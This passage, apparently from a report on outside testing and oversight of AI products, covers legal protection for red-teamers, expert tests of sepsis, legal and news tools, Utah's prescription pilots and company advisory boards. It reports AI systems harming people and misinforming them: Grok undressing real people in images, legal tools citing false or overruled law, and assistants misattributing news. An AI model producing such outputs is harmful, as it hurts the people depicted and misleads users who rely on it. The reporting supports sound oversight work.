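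The Center for Countering Digital Hate knew these risks from experience when it counted Grok's images, because X had sued it in 2023 over earlier research on hate speech. X claimed that the center had broken its terms by collecting posts and had cost it tens of millions of dollars in advertising. A judge dismissed the suit in March 2024, writing that it was about "punishing the Defendants for their speech", and X appealed. Such a case can take up much of a small charity's money and time even if the charity wins.

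Governments can retaliate too. On 23 December 2025, six days before X launched the editing feature, the US State Department announced visa bans on five Europeans whom it accused of pressing American platforms to censor people. One was Imran Ahmed, the center's chief executive and a permanent US resident. Two days later a judge temporarily barred the government from detaining him. Researchers can also lose funding. In April 2025 the US National Science Foundation cancelled misinformation research grants that many academics who study online platforms had relied on.

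Users who speak up can also lose income. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Elon Musk's children, was a target of the Grok images, and she says X stopped her from earning money from her posts after she complained.

More routinely, the product may change before anyone can confirm a result. In March 2023 OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, a coding model that researchers had used in about a hundred papers. It kept the model available to researchers after they objected. Small, unannounced updates are harder to deal with. If a fault disappears a week after publication, the company may have fixed it, blocked the published examples, or replaced the model for another reason. Testers can partly protect themselves by saving every output with its date and keeping some test cases secret for a retest.

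### Safe harbors

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to commit to a legal safe harbor, which would protect good-faith testers from lawsuits, and a technical safe harbor, which would protect them from losing their accounts. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support.

A company might object that anyone it catches seeking bomb-making instructions could claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or other independent bodies could vouch for testers in advance, or that companies could offer a fair appeal after suspending an account. With either safeguard, the company being tested would no longer decide alone who counts as a legitimate researcher.

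Software security researchers already have such protections, but these don't fit AI testing well. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group, argued that the law needs to explicitly cover tests for bias, discrimination and harmful outputs. A researcher who steals a password in a security test may therefore have clearer protection than one who shows that a chatbot gives worse advice to women.

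In early 2024, companies' own promises had the same gap. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta had safe harbors for security research, but Anthropic and Meta reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a tester was acting in good faith. OpenAI extended its policy to academic research on model safety after seeing a draft of the proposal, though Longpre and colleagues found the policy's limits unclear.

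The 2025 transparency index includes an indicator for whether a company discloses its policy on suing good-faith testers. IBM met all seven indicators in that group, including this one, while xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Midjourney met none. A company could meet this indicator by disclosing a policy that allows such lawsuits, so even IBM's result doesn't prove that testers are safe from them.

The most detailed promise is in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter. Signatories agree to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, and not to retaliate, legally or technically, when evaluators test a model or publish the findings. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data or threaten anyone with what they find. The company can normally delay publication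 by no more than 30 business days.

This protection is much stronger than a promise that depends on whether the company thinks a tester acted in good faith. But it covers evaluators whom the company has accepted under its own published criteria, so someone who simply opens an account and starts testing may not be protected.

### Shared reports and access to data

Even a well-protected tester may not know whom to tell about a flaw. At the Stanford workshop, Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, described getting models to reveal personal information from their training data. He said it was unclear whom to inform when many other companies had built the flawed model into their products. He usually wrote a paper and posted it online, where attackers can also read about the flaw.

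Longpre and colleagues proposed a remedy in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). Testers would fill in a standard report saying which system they tested, what happened and how to reproduce it. Developers would accept reports about all kinds of flaws, not only security holes. A shared centre would pass each report to every company that might be affected, which would be particularly useful for tricks that work on several companies' models. The reports would also create a dated record that a developer knew about a flaw. That record could later help a court or regulator, which may be one reason developers would be wary of joining.

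The EU's Digital Services Act gives some researchers a legal right to data from online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers who study risks to the public in the EU, including those at nonprofits, can request data that is already public, such as posts and how many people saw them. Since 29 October 2025, academic researchers have also been able to apply through a national regulator for data that isn't public. They have to disclose their funding, be independent of commercial interests and show that they can keep the data secure.

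In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the act for several breaches, including obstructing researchers' access to public data. The right of access covers what Grok posts on X because X is a large platform. It doesn't cover a chatbot merely because millions of people use it, and private conversations with chatbots leave no public posts to count. If Grok had sent its images only to the people who asked for them, AI Forensics could not have measured how many users were undressing strangers.

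## Domain experts testing products in their own field

Anyone who looked at Grok's images could see that it was undressing people, but other faults in AI products are visible only to someone who knows the field. In 2024, a legal research tool described the abortion-rights test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992) as current law, although the US Supreme Court had overruled that decision in 2022. The case was real, so software that looks for invented cases would have missed the error, but most American lawyers would have noticed it immediately.

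Developers also hire professionals to test their products, but outside professionals may find more because they can try a product on their own patients or clients and know which mistakes matter in practice.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that damages the organs, and doctors need to treat it quickly. Epic, which supplies electronic patient record systems to US hospitals, offered them a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis and alerted staff to high scores. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that the model scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it, so guessing would get 0.5.

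In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues tested Epic's model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and measured an AUC of only 0.63. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays in which patients developed sepsis, or 67%. It raised alerts for 18% of all stays, and only about one alert in eight concerned a patient with sepsis.

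The researchers used their medical knowledge to decide which scores to count. They left out scores from after sepsis had set in, because a warning is much less useful by then. When they added scores from the next three hours, the AUC rose to 0.80, which is within Epic's range. Epic's figure may therefore have been accurate but partly based on scores that came too late to be of much use to doctors. The researchers also checked how often the model's alerts could have given doctors new information. It flagged just 183 patients with sepsis (7% of the total) who had not received antibiotics promptly.

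Epic objected that a hospital should tune the model to its own patients before using it. Tuning might well have helped, but hospitals needed to know how much the model's performance varied. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that independent tests of the first version produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than a coin toss, to 0.83.

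Epic released a second version in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the main changes are that Epic now trains the model on each hospital's own data and uses an international consensus definition of sepsis. Both changes fit the criticism, although Epic may also have had other reasons for them. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, researchers tested the new version on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems and measured AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92. It still produced many false alarms, and its performance varied so much between hospitals that the researchers advised each hospital to run its own test.

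The improvement came slowly. Wong and colleagues' data ended in October 2019, but their paper did not appear until June 2021, so hospitals used the model for another 20 months before they could read the results.

### Legal research tools sold as free of hallucinations

Lawyers face a similar problem with software that answers legal questions. These tools search a database of cases and statutes, then use a language model to write an answer from the results. One vendor advertised this method as "eliminating" hallucinations, and LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" legal citations.

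*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and Surani, 2024) tested these claims with more than 200 legal questions. The researchers registered their plan in advance so that they couldn't adjust it to suit the results. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it stated the law wrongly or cited a source that didn't support it. LexisNexis's tool, Lexis+ AI, hallucinated 17% of the time and answered 65% of the questions accurately. Thomson Reuters' Westlaw tool hallucinated 33% of the time and was accurate 42% of the time. The company's other tool, Ask Practical Law AI, hallucinated 17% of the time but gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions. GPT-4, a general-purpose model without a legal database, hallucinated 43% of the time.

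The legal tools were therefore better than an ordinary chatbot, but still far from free of hallucinations. LexisNexis may have promised only that its linked citations would lead to real documents, but a lawyer can still lose an argument by citing a real case that doesn't support it.

Thomson Reuters at first refused to let the researchers test its Westlaw tool, so they published results for Ask Practical Law AI. The company complained that this was the wrong product for such questions and then let them test the Westlaw tool, which hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI. The company also said that in its own tests, the Westlaw tool was about 90% accurate on the kinds of question its customers ask. The researchers had deliberately included difficult questions and some with false premises, which probably explains part of the difference between their results and the company's.

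Vendors have stayed wary of outside tests. LexisNexis withdrew its tool from a comparison that the testing company Vals AI published in February 2025. The 2024 error rates are a poor guide to the products on sale now, because vendors have since replaced the models inside them. A lawyer would need a new test after each replacement.

### Journalists grading answers about the news

In the largest expert test of AI assistants on news, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They checked whether each answer was accurate, cited its sources properly, separated opinion from fact and gave enough context. The European Broadcasting Union's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) reported that 45% of the answers misrepresented the news in some significant way.

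The 45% figure covers sourcing problems as well as false answers. MediaPost's *AI Assistants Provide Answers Full Of Errors, Study Says* reports that 31% of answers had missing, misleading or wrong attributions, the most common problem, and 20% contained invented or outdated details. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing. Invented or outdated details matter most to someone who only wants to know who won an election, but a broadcaster can lose its audience's trust if an assistant attributes a claim to it that it never made.

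The broadcasters also have money at stake, because assistants use their journalism and may take their readers. The head of DW, a German broadcaster that took part, used the results to call for regulation and a "fair share in the returns" from broadcasters' content, according to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. The assistants' makers might reasonably want someone else to regrade a sample of the answers.

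The October 2025 results appear to be from the latest round, but they describe older versions of the products, because the journalists collected the answers in May and June 2025. The EBU and BBC compared two rounds of the BBC's own tests and found that the share of answers with significant problems had fallen from 51% to 37% in about six months. Today's assistants may be considerably better, but tests of earlier versions can't measure that improvement.

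### Cryptographers and Anthropic's lattice results

Experts can work much faster when a developer shows them a result before publishing it. On 16 November 2026, Anthropic sent several cryptographers its findings about lattice cryptography, which protects data using problems about grids of points in many dimensions. Governments and companies are adopting it because future quantum computers could break many of the systems they use now. The findings included a new quantum attack on some structured lattices, whose regular patterns make encryption more efficient. The US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA use structured lattices.

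The cryptographers' panel published Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) on 30 November, two weeks after Anthropic had shared the results. They concluded that the attack does not break either standard. Its running time is roughly

n^(poly(k) · log n),

where *n* is the size of each structured block, *k* is the number of blocks, and poly(k) is some polynomial in *k*. If *k* stays fixed and *n* grows, the attack gets harder much more slowly than cryptographers had expected. But ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep *n* at 256 and raise *k* to increase security, and *k* is in the exponent. The group estimated that breaking even the smallest versions would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits.

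The group recommended that organisations keep using these standards, because existing systems are much easier for a quantum computer to break. Without that advice, a reader who knew only that Anthropic had discovered a fast attack might have stopped using them. The group also expected researchers to improve the attack, so it advised organisations to choose the highest security level they can support and to make their encryption easy to replace. A day later, Ryan (2026), writing for the security firm Trail of Bits in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, agreed that the attack does not break lattice-based cryptography.

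Cryptographers could check the attack from the mathematics alone, without access to the AI that found it. They had much less evidence for judging Anthropic's statement that it had found no better attack on ordinary computers. A failed search is reassuring only if the searchers tried hard, and outsiders can't infer that from a published proof. The group therefore asked AI companies to report what they tried, which systems withstood attack, and how much effort they spent on each.

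### Counting repaired software flaws

Experts have disagreed more about Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026 and uses the company's Mythos model to look for security flaws in important software. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws it finds in open-source programs. The programs' maintainers then have to fix the flaws.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reported that the ledger listed 37,966 findings on 2 November but marked only 217 as fixed. Over the previous two months, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. VulnCheck called this "a staggering failure".

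Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the criticism with Anthropic's own dashboard. The dashboard counts 629 flaws that maintainers have patched, including those patched by maintainers who never replied to Anthropic. The company had reported only 5,087 of its findings to maintainers. Dividing the 217 fixes by all the findings gives a fix rate of 0.6%, while dividing the 629 patches by the findings that maintainers had received gives about 12%. The second calculation is a fairer measure of how useful the reports are, but the first shows how much faster flaws have been found than fixed.

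Anthropic claims that 94.2% of its findings are real, but that rate applies only to the 6,376 findings, about 17% of the total, that outside security firms had checked. Anthropic counts duplicates as real, along with flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. It explains these choices on its dashboard and calls the number of patches a more reliable measure.

Maintainers sometimes disagree with security researchers about what counts as a flaw. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic, confirmed six as minor and had yet to assess nine. VulnCheck links these reports to a newer scanning service that sends some findings to maintainers without an outside check, so the rejections don't disprove the 94.2% figure. But a security firm may confirm that a bug exists without knowing the program well enough to tell whether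 an attacker could reach it.

The critics have interests of their own. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, and Cornelißen runs a small AI scanning project. Both could check Anthropic's claims because the company publishes the ledger, although it chooses when to post updates. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that Anthropic left the ledger unchanged from May until September.

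### How a finding gets consequences

A vendor can ignore an expert's paper unless someone with power over its product or customers acts on the findings. Hospitals have some of that power. The University of Michigan's hospital switched off Epic's sepsis alerts in April 2020, more than a year before Wong and colleagues published their study, because the model was raising too many false alarms as the pandemic changed the mix of patients. A hospital that tests a tool on its own patients can act on the results immediately. But it may struggle to threaten a supplier like Epic with a lost sale, since replacing the record system costs far more than switching off one model.

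Professional bodies can set rules for their members. In July 2024 the American Bar Association advised US lawyers that they must understand the limits of the AI tools they use and check the output as carefully as the task requires. The advice puts the duty on lawyers, so it affects vendors only if lawyers start to prefer tools that need less checking.

Courts too have mostly punished lawyers rather than AI vendors. In May 2025 a court-appointed official in California ordered two law firms to pay $31,100 over a brief in which about nine of 27 citations were wrong, including at least two to cases that didn't exist. A lawyer had prepared an outline using Google's Gemini and two Thomson Reuters products. The decision didn't establish which tool had made the mistakes, and the official penalised neither Google nor Thomson Reuters. State officials can challenge a vendor's advertising, as Texas did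 with Pieces Technologies, but a court that finds an invented case in a brief is usually judging the lawyer who signed it.

Publicity can push a developer to act when an error appears under the expert's own name. In December 2024 the BBC complained that Apple's AI had summarised one of its news alerts with a false headline saying that a murder suspect had shot himself. Apple suspended AI summaries for news apps the following month.

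### Doctors reviewing AI prescriptions in Utah

A licensing authority can require expert checks before a product reaches many people. Utah does this through temporary agreements that relax particular rules for an AI company. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office can't grant these agreements without the agency that regulates the field.

Under one such agreement, an AI from the company Nolla Health can issue new prescriptions for acne creams and gels to adults in Utah until October 2027. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes how doctors' checks on the AI loosen over time. For the first 100 patients, a doctor must approve every prescription before the patient receives it. For the next 500, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and a doctor reviews them each day. After that, a doctor reviews a sample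 each week.

The early checks can catch common mistakes but not rare ones. If doctors find no dangerous prescriptions among the first 100 patients, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3%. A rate near 3% may be acceptable for acne creams, especially as the AI can choose only from approved treatments, but it would be alarming for heart drugs. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases, but doctors who see the AI's answer first may agree with it too readily. In a stronger test, they would choose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice.

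Company doctors do at least some of the checking. Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, is one of the physicians overseeing its pilot. Utah has an earlier agreement with Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires monthly reports on how often doctors agree with the AI, including trends noticed by the company's "in-house licensed physicians". These doctors work for a company that benefits if the AI advances to the next stage. The state also receives complaints and excerpts from a random sample of cases, and it can end the agreement at any time. Utah could reduce the conflict of interest by paying other doctors to recheck a random sample, as Gujarat did with pollution readings.

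Eleven of the fourteen members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter to the state on 20 April 2026 recommending immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot. Officials refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), they pointed out that a doctor was still approving every renewal, invited the board to review the results, and reminded it that its role was advisory.

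The board had expertise but no power to stop the pilot. Its members may also have wanted to protect doctors' control over prescribing, but that wouldn't make their safety concerns wrong. In its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), the campaign group Public Citizen warned that such pilots make human review "episodic rather than continuous". Reviewing every prescription forever would remove most of the savings, so it is more useful to ask whether the weekly sample is large enough to reveal a problem before many patients are harmed.

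### Who pays the experts

Wong and colleagues worked at a university whose hospital used Epic's model, so they had good reason to find its faults. AI developers pay many of the other experts who test their products. For example, Anthropic relies on outside security firms to check Glasswing's findings, and some companies have advisory councils of doctors or other specialists.

Experts who help write a test may not know who is paying for it. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI commissioned mathematicians to write difficult problems for a test called FrontierMath. In December OpenAI announced an impressive score on it, and Epoch revealed only then that OpenAI had funded the work and could see most of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians said they hadn't known. OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on the problems, but outsiders had to trust that it kept its word. Epoch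 later acknowledged that it should have been more open with the mathematicians.

### Turning expert judgment into automated graders

Experts are expensive, and they can't grade every answer from every new model. One alternative is to build an AI grader that applies their standards. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) tried this on AI answers about political news in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*. They work mainly at Forum AI, a company that builds such graders.

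The researchers first asked senior experts to judge real answers and explain their reasoning, then turned the explanations into written rules. Two other experts separately applied the rules to the same answers, and a senior expert settled their disagreements. The researchers then adjusted an AI grader until it reproduced the settled labels, and tested it on answers they had set aside.

The experts only partly agreed with one another. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, they scored 0.83 on what type of source an answer cited, 0.72 on whether the answer was neutral, and 0.65 on which way a biased answer leaned. The last score was just below the researchers' minimum of 0.67. The grader matched the settled labels fairly well, scoring 0.86 out of 1 for neutrality on F1, a measure that penalises both false alarms and missed cases.

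Expert guidance seemed to help a great deal. The guided grader's agreement with the experts on which sources were unreliable was 0.79, compared with 0.03 and 0.30 for two AI agents that wrote their own rules. The comparison was somewhat unfair because those agents had no expert labels to learn from and only one chance to revise their work. The guided grader was much weaker at ranking whole answers by the quality of their sources, and its ranking had a correlation of only 0.37 with the experts' ranking.

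The researchers acknowledge that the method hides some disagreement. If two experts disagree about whether an answer is neutral and a third decides, the grader learns the decision but not that the case was close. A different panel might have taught it different standards. The graders also can't yet check whether the facts in an answer are right, although invented and outdated details were among the main problems the broadcasters' journalists found.

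A developer can also use the method on its own products. OpenAI published a test called HealthBench in 2025, for which 262 doctors helped write criteria for good answers to health questions. An OpenAI model then graded the answers. Other researchers can rerun the test because OpenAI released it, but the company chose the doctors, the questions and the grader.

An automated grader can also go out of date without anyone noticing. One that lawyers trained in 2021 would have accepted *Casey* as current law, and would have kept doing so after the Supreme Court overruled the case, unless somebody updated the grader.

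## Advisory councils and boards created by companies

Some companies appoint standing groups of outsiders who can comment on product plans. Such a group may catch a problem much earlier than experts who test the finished product, but the company decides how much power the group has.

### What gives a council power

The maker of an AI scribe might set up a council of doctors and patients. If the maker can drop members whenever it likes, it may drop its critics. If it also sets the agenda, the council could spend a year on the wording of a patient leaflet and never discuss invented diagnoses. Members need to see error rates and unreleased versions to give useful advice. If they can't publish that advice, the maker can ignore it without customers finding out.

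The company also has to decide whether to promise to obey the council, only to respond to it publicly, or neither. A duty to respond is much weaker than a duty to obey, but a company that has rejected a warning in writing can't easily claim later that nobody foresaw the harm.

Five real bodies differ a good deal on these points.

| Body | Who chose the members | What it works on | Can it publish? | What the company must do |
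|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's external AI council (2019) | Google | Questions for four planned meetings | Google planned to publish a summary | Nothing |
| Axon's ethics board (2018–2022) | Axon | Axon's products, including planned ones | Yes | Nothing |
| Meta's Oversight Board (since 2020) | Meta chose the co-chairs, then chose the other first members with them | Appeals that the board selects, and questions from Meta | Yes | Obey on individual posts; answer policy advice |
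| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (since 2023) | Anthropic chose the first trustees, who choose their successors | Electing directors, and some safety decisions | No regular public reports | Accept the directors it elects |
| OpenAI's well-being council (since 2025) | OpenAI | Topics discussed with OpenAI's staff | OpenAI announced no such right | Nothing |

### Google and Axon

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. Its eight members were supposed to meet four times that year to discuss subjects such as face recognition. One member was Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove her because of her statements about transgender people and immigrants. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, resigned. Google dissolved the council on 4 April,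 before it had met.

A politically mixed council is a reasonable aim for a company whose customers hold a wide range of political views. But Google picked the members itself and didn't explain whom they were meant to represent, so it had no good answer when people objected to one of them. The council also wasn't a separate legal entity, so Google could dissolve it just by announcing the decision in a blog post.

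In 2019 the ethics board of Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, published a report advising against face recognition on the cameras, partly because the technology was less accurate for some groups of people. Axon agreed to hold off, but in December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that could recognise faces.

In 2022 Axon consulted its AI ethics board about a small police trial of drones carrying Tasers, and the members voted eight to four against it. A few weeks later, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, then announced that the company would develop Taser drones to stop school shootings, a much bigger plan than the one the board had rejected. Within days, nine of the twelve members resigned and Axon paused the project.

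The members can't take all the credit, since many other people also criticised the drones. But only they could say that Axon had asked its own advisers and ignored their answer. They could make this protest only once, because after resigning they no longer saw Axon's plans. The company later set up a new advisory council.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board can overrule the company on particular posts. Users of Facebook, Instagram and Threads can appeal Meta's decisions to remove or keep content to the board, which picks a small number of cases. The Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* explains that Meta must carry out all the board's case decisions. The board's policy advice isn't binding, but Meta (2023) says it responds to it publicly within 60 days.

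In September 2026, the Oversight Board made Facebook take down two deepfakes, one of a local politician in Scotland and the other of a Muslim campaigner. It also gave Meta nine pieces of policy advice, according to *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate* (Constantin, 2026). Meta had to remove the deepfakes but may reject all of the advice, although the advice could affect far more people.

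It is hard to say how often Meta follows the Oversight Board's advice. The board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* reports that Meta had finished implementing, was still implementing, or said it was already following 74% of 317 recommendations. The share that led Meta to complete a new change must therefore be lower than 74%.

The Oversight Board asks Meta for evidence that it has made the changes the board recommended. *Tracking the Implementation of Our Recommendations* separates changes that Meta has demonstrated with published information from those it has only reported. This is a better check than most AI developers face on their own promises.

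Meta's newer figures are less informative. In Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, Turner (2026) writes that the company had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025. A response can be a refusal, so that number doesn't measure compliance. In the appendix, Meta lists 21 recommendations as complete, 49 as in progress, 17 as long-term work and two as needing no further updates. These 89 are only part of the 326, so they don't give an overall completion rate either.

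Some of the advice has changed Meta's products. In 2024, the company adopted a recommendation to label content made or altered by AI, according to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025). Meta also followed advice to give users more specific notices when it removed their posts after a government complained that the posts broke local law.

But counting recommendations gives minor and major advice equal weight. The board once reviewed cross-check, a program that gives posts by prominent users an extra review before Meta removes them. Engadget's *Meta agrees to change VIP 'cross-check' program* reports that Meta adopted 26 of the 32 recommendations at least in part. Meta rejected a recommendation to disclose which politicians and businesses were in the program. Outsiders would have needed those names to check whether Meta was too lenient with those users.

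The board also cannot stop Meta from rewriting the company's rules. In January 2025 Meta loosened its policy on hateful speech, allowing users to call gay people mentally ill, and stopped proactively scanning for less severe violations. The board responded in April with 17 recommendations, according to The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025). It had to judge later posts by rules it had not approved, though it could also consider Meta's human rights commitments. In a review of its first five years, the board acknowledged "frustrations" (Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work*).

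Meta pays for its Oversight Board through a separate trust, which makes it difficult to cut off the money after an unwelcome ruling. In May 2026, Meta committed funds through 2028, on top of an earlier promise of at least $30 million a year (Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026)). The board's funding is therefore fairly secure in the short term, but its members know that Meta will have to decide whether to renew it.

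### OpenAI's council and the erotic chatbot

OpenAI introduced a council of eight outside experts in October 2025 to advise it on how ChatGPT affects people's emotions and mental health. The experts also ask questions and help define healthy use of AI. OpenAI still makes the decisions, and its *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) states, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make".

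The council's members have influenced some features. OpenAI consulted several of them about which parental controls to build first and how to word the alerts parents receive when a teenager may be in distress. It also worked with council experts on a feature that lets adult users choose someone to be notified when they may need support, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). In these cases the company already wanted to build the feature and needed help doing it well.

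The council's first known disagreement with OpenAI was over a plan for ChatGPT to offer erotica to adults, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced hours after the company introduced the council. When OpenAI briefed the council on this "adult mode" in January 2026, the members unanimously objected, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. They argued that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that children would get around the age checks. OpenAI had already told them it planned to go ahead.

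One reason to worry about children was that OpenAI's age-detection system at times mistook about 12% of minors for adults. With roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, that error rate would misclassify about 12 million children, though presumably not all of them would have requested erotica.

OpenAI postponed the launch in early March and shelved it indefinitely later that month. The council wanted this outcome but may not have caused it. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that engineers struggled to train a model to write erotica without also producing illegal scenarios, and that some employees thought the project didn't fit the company's mission. Investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside", and the article suggests their objection may have been decisive.

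OpenAI continued when only its advisers were known to object, and stopped after others with more power over the company also complained. This suggests that the advisers' warnings weren't enough by themselves, although they may have helped persuade the investors.

A later version of OpenAI's announcement lists six council members instead of eight. Sara Johansen is no longer listed, and in August 2026 OpenAI's *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026) quoted a Dr. Sara Johansen as the company's head of mental health and well-being product policy. If she is the same person, the council lost an outside adviser to OpenAI's staff. Such a move isn't improper, but advisers who might want a job at the company have a reason to stay on good terms with it.

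### A trust that elects directors

In 2023, Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust, run by outsiders with no financial stake in the company. The trustees hold a special class of shares that lets them elect some of its directors, starting with one of five and rising in stages to a majority. In 2025, they appointed Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, to the board.

Directors can replace the chief executive, which no advisory council can do. The trustees also choose their own successors, so Anthropic's managers can't simply replace a trustee who displeases them. On paper, this makes the Trust the strongest of the five bodies.

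The Trust's power over Anthropic is indirect. The trustees choose directors but don't instruct them, and the directors must consider shareholders' interests as well as the company's public mission. To protect investors, Anthropic's original design also let a large enough majority of shareholders change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

The Trust also has to approve if the company relies heavily on rivals' behaviour to justify a risky model. It had less say over the promise to pause, because the policy containing that promise only required the board to consult the Trust before making changes. Outsiders can't easily judge how strongly the trustees challenge the company, because the trustees don't publish regular reports on their work.

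Even a board with full legal control may be unable to enforce its decision in a crisis if it hasn't persuaded the employees and investors the company depends on. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed CEO Sam Altman. Almost all of the company's employees threatened to leave, investors pressed for his return, and he was back within five days. Most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him then left the board.

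### Who companies consult when they build AI

Most AI products have no well-known advisory council, so ordinary development practices matter more for most users. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, surveyed 130 people who work on AI systems and asked each about one system. The outside groups these respondents most often involved were typical end-users (58%) and domain experts (23%).

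Developers were much less likely to involve people who were affected by a system but didn't use it. Only 11% of respondents said they had involved such people, while 32% said their system affected non-users. These two groups of respondents only partly overlapped. Of the 42 whose systems affected non-users, six had involved any, compared with eight of the other 88. The difference is too small to tell whether expecting to affect non-users made developers any more likely to consult them.

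The usual methods were prototype testing (42%) and usability testing (41%), both of which happen after someone has decided what the product is for. A patient testing an AI scribe can say that its letters are confusing, but by then it is rather late to ask whether the hospital should record consultations at all. None of the ten interviewees said that users or affected people had helped choose a system's purpose.

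Commercial interests explain much of this pattern. Only 11% of respondents cited giving affected people some agency as a reason to involve outsiders. One interviewee told managers about serious risks to a vulnerable group and found that they cared only about the company's reputation: "when it's bad press and it's gonna affect our numbers, we'll do a bit".

The sample limits how far these figures apply. The researchers recruited 99 of the respondents through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They couldn't filter directly for people who work on AI there, so they used screening questions. Of all respondents, 82% were men, 84% lived in Europe, and a quarter had less than a year's experience with AI systems. Most of the systems were for use inside organisations, so the survey is a poor guide to the companies that make the leading chatbots. The recruitment materials also mentioned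 stakeholder involvement, which probably attracted people interested in it, so the true rates may be even lower.

Regulation might help get affected non-users involved. Ten of the 58 respondents in regulated industries had involved them, compared with three of 62 in other industries, but this difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for making fifteen such comparisons. The clearest difference was that regulated companies were about twice as likely to involve their own lawyers.

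A broader review, *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), found a similar pattern. It covered 161 studies of people who build AI, published between 2019 and August 2025. Companies had begun to work with end-users, domain experts and the people who label their data, but often had trouble making the collaboration meaningful. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft, though their conclusions are unflattering to the industry.

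Of the 161 studies in the review, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. Researchers therefore know very little about whether consulting someone made a product safer, though they know quite a lot about what developers say they do. Only nine of the studies included participants from Asia.

Companies can also consult their own developers, who may not ask for the same things as outsiders. *Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) describes a workshop on the EU AI Act at a startup where Jarvers led AI governance. The developers favoured requirements that helped users or made their own work easier. They saw requirements meant for verification as box-ticking, although an outside auditor would depend on the records those requirements produce.

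### Asking the public to write a chatbot's rules

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 American adults to help write rules for a chatbot. The participants were chosen to resemble the population in age, sex, income and region. In this experiment, Collective Constitutional AI, they could use an online tool called Polis to vote on other people's proposed rules or add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

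The software divided the participants into two groups by how they voted. The researchers kept statements that had strong support in both groups, removed duplicates, and rewrote the rest as instructions for training. About half of these rules overlapped with those Anthropic's staff had written. The public's rules put more emphasis on objectivity and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities.

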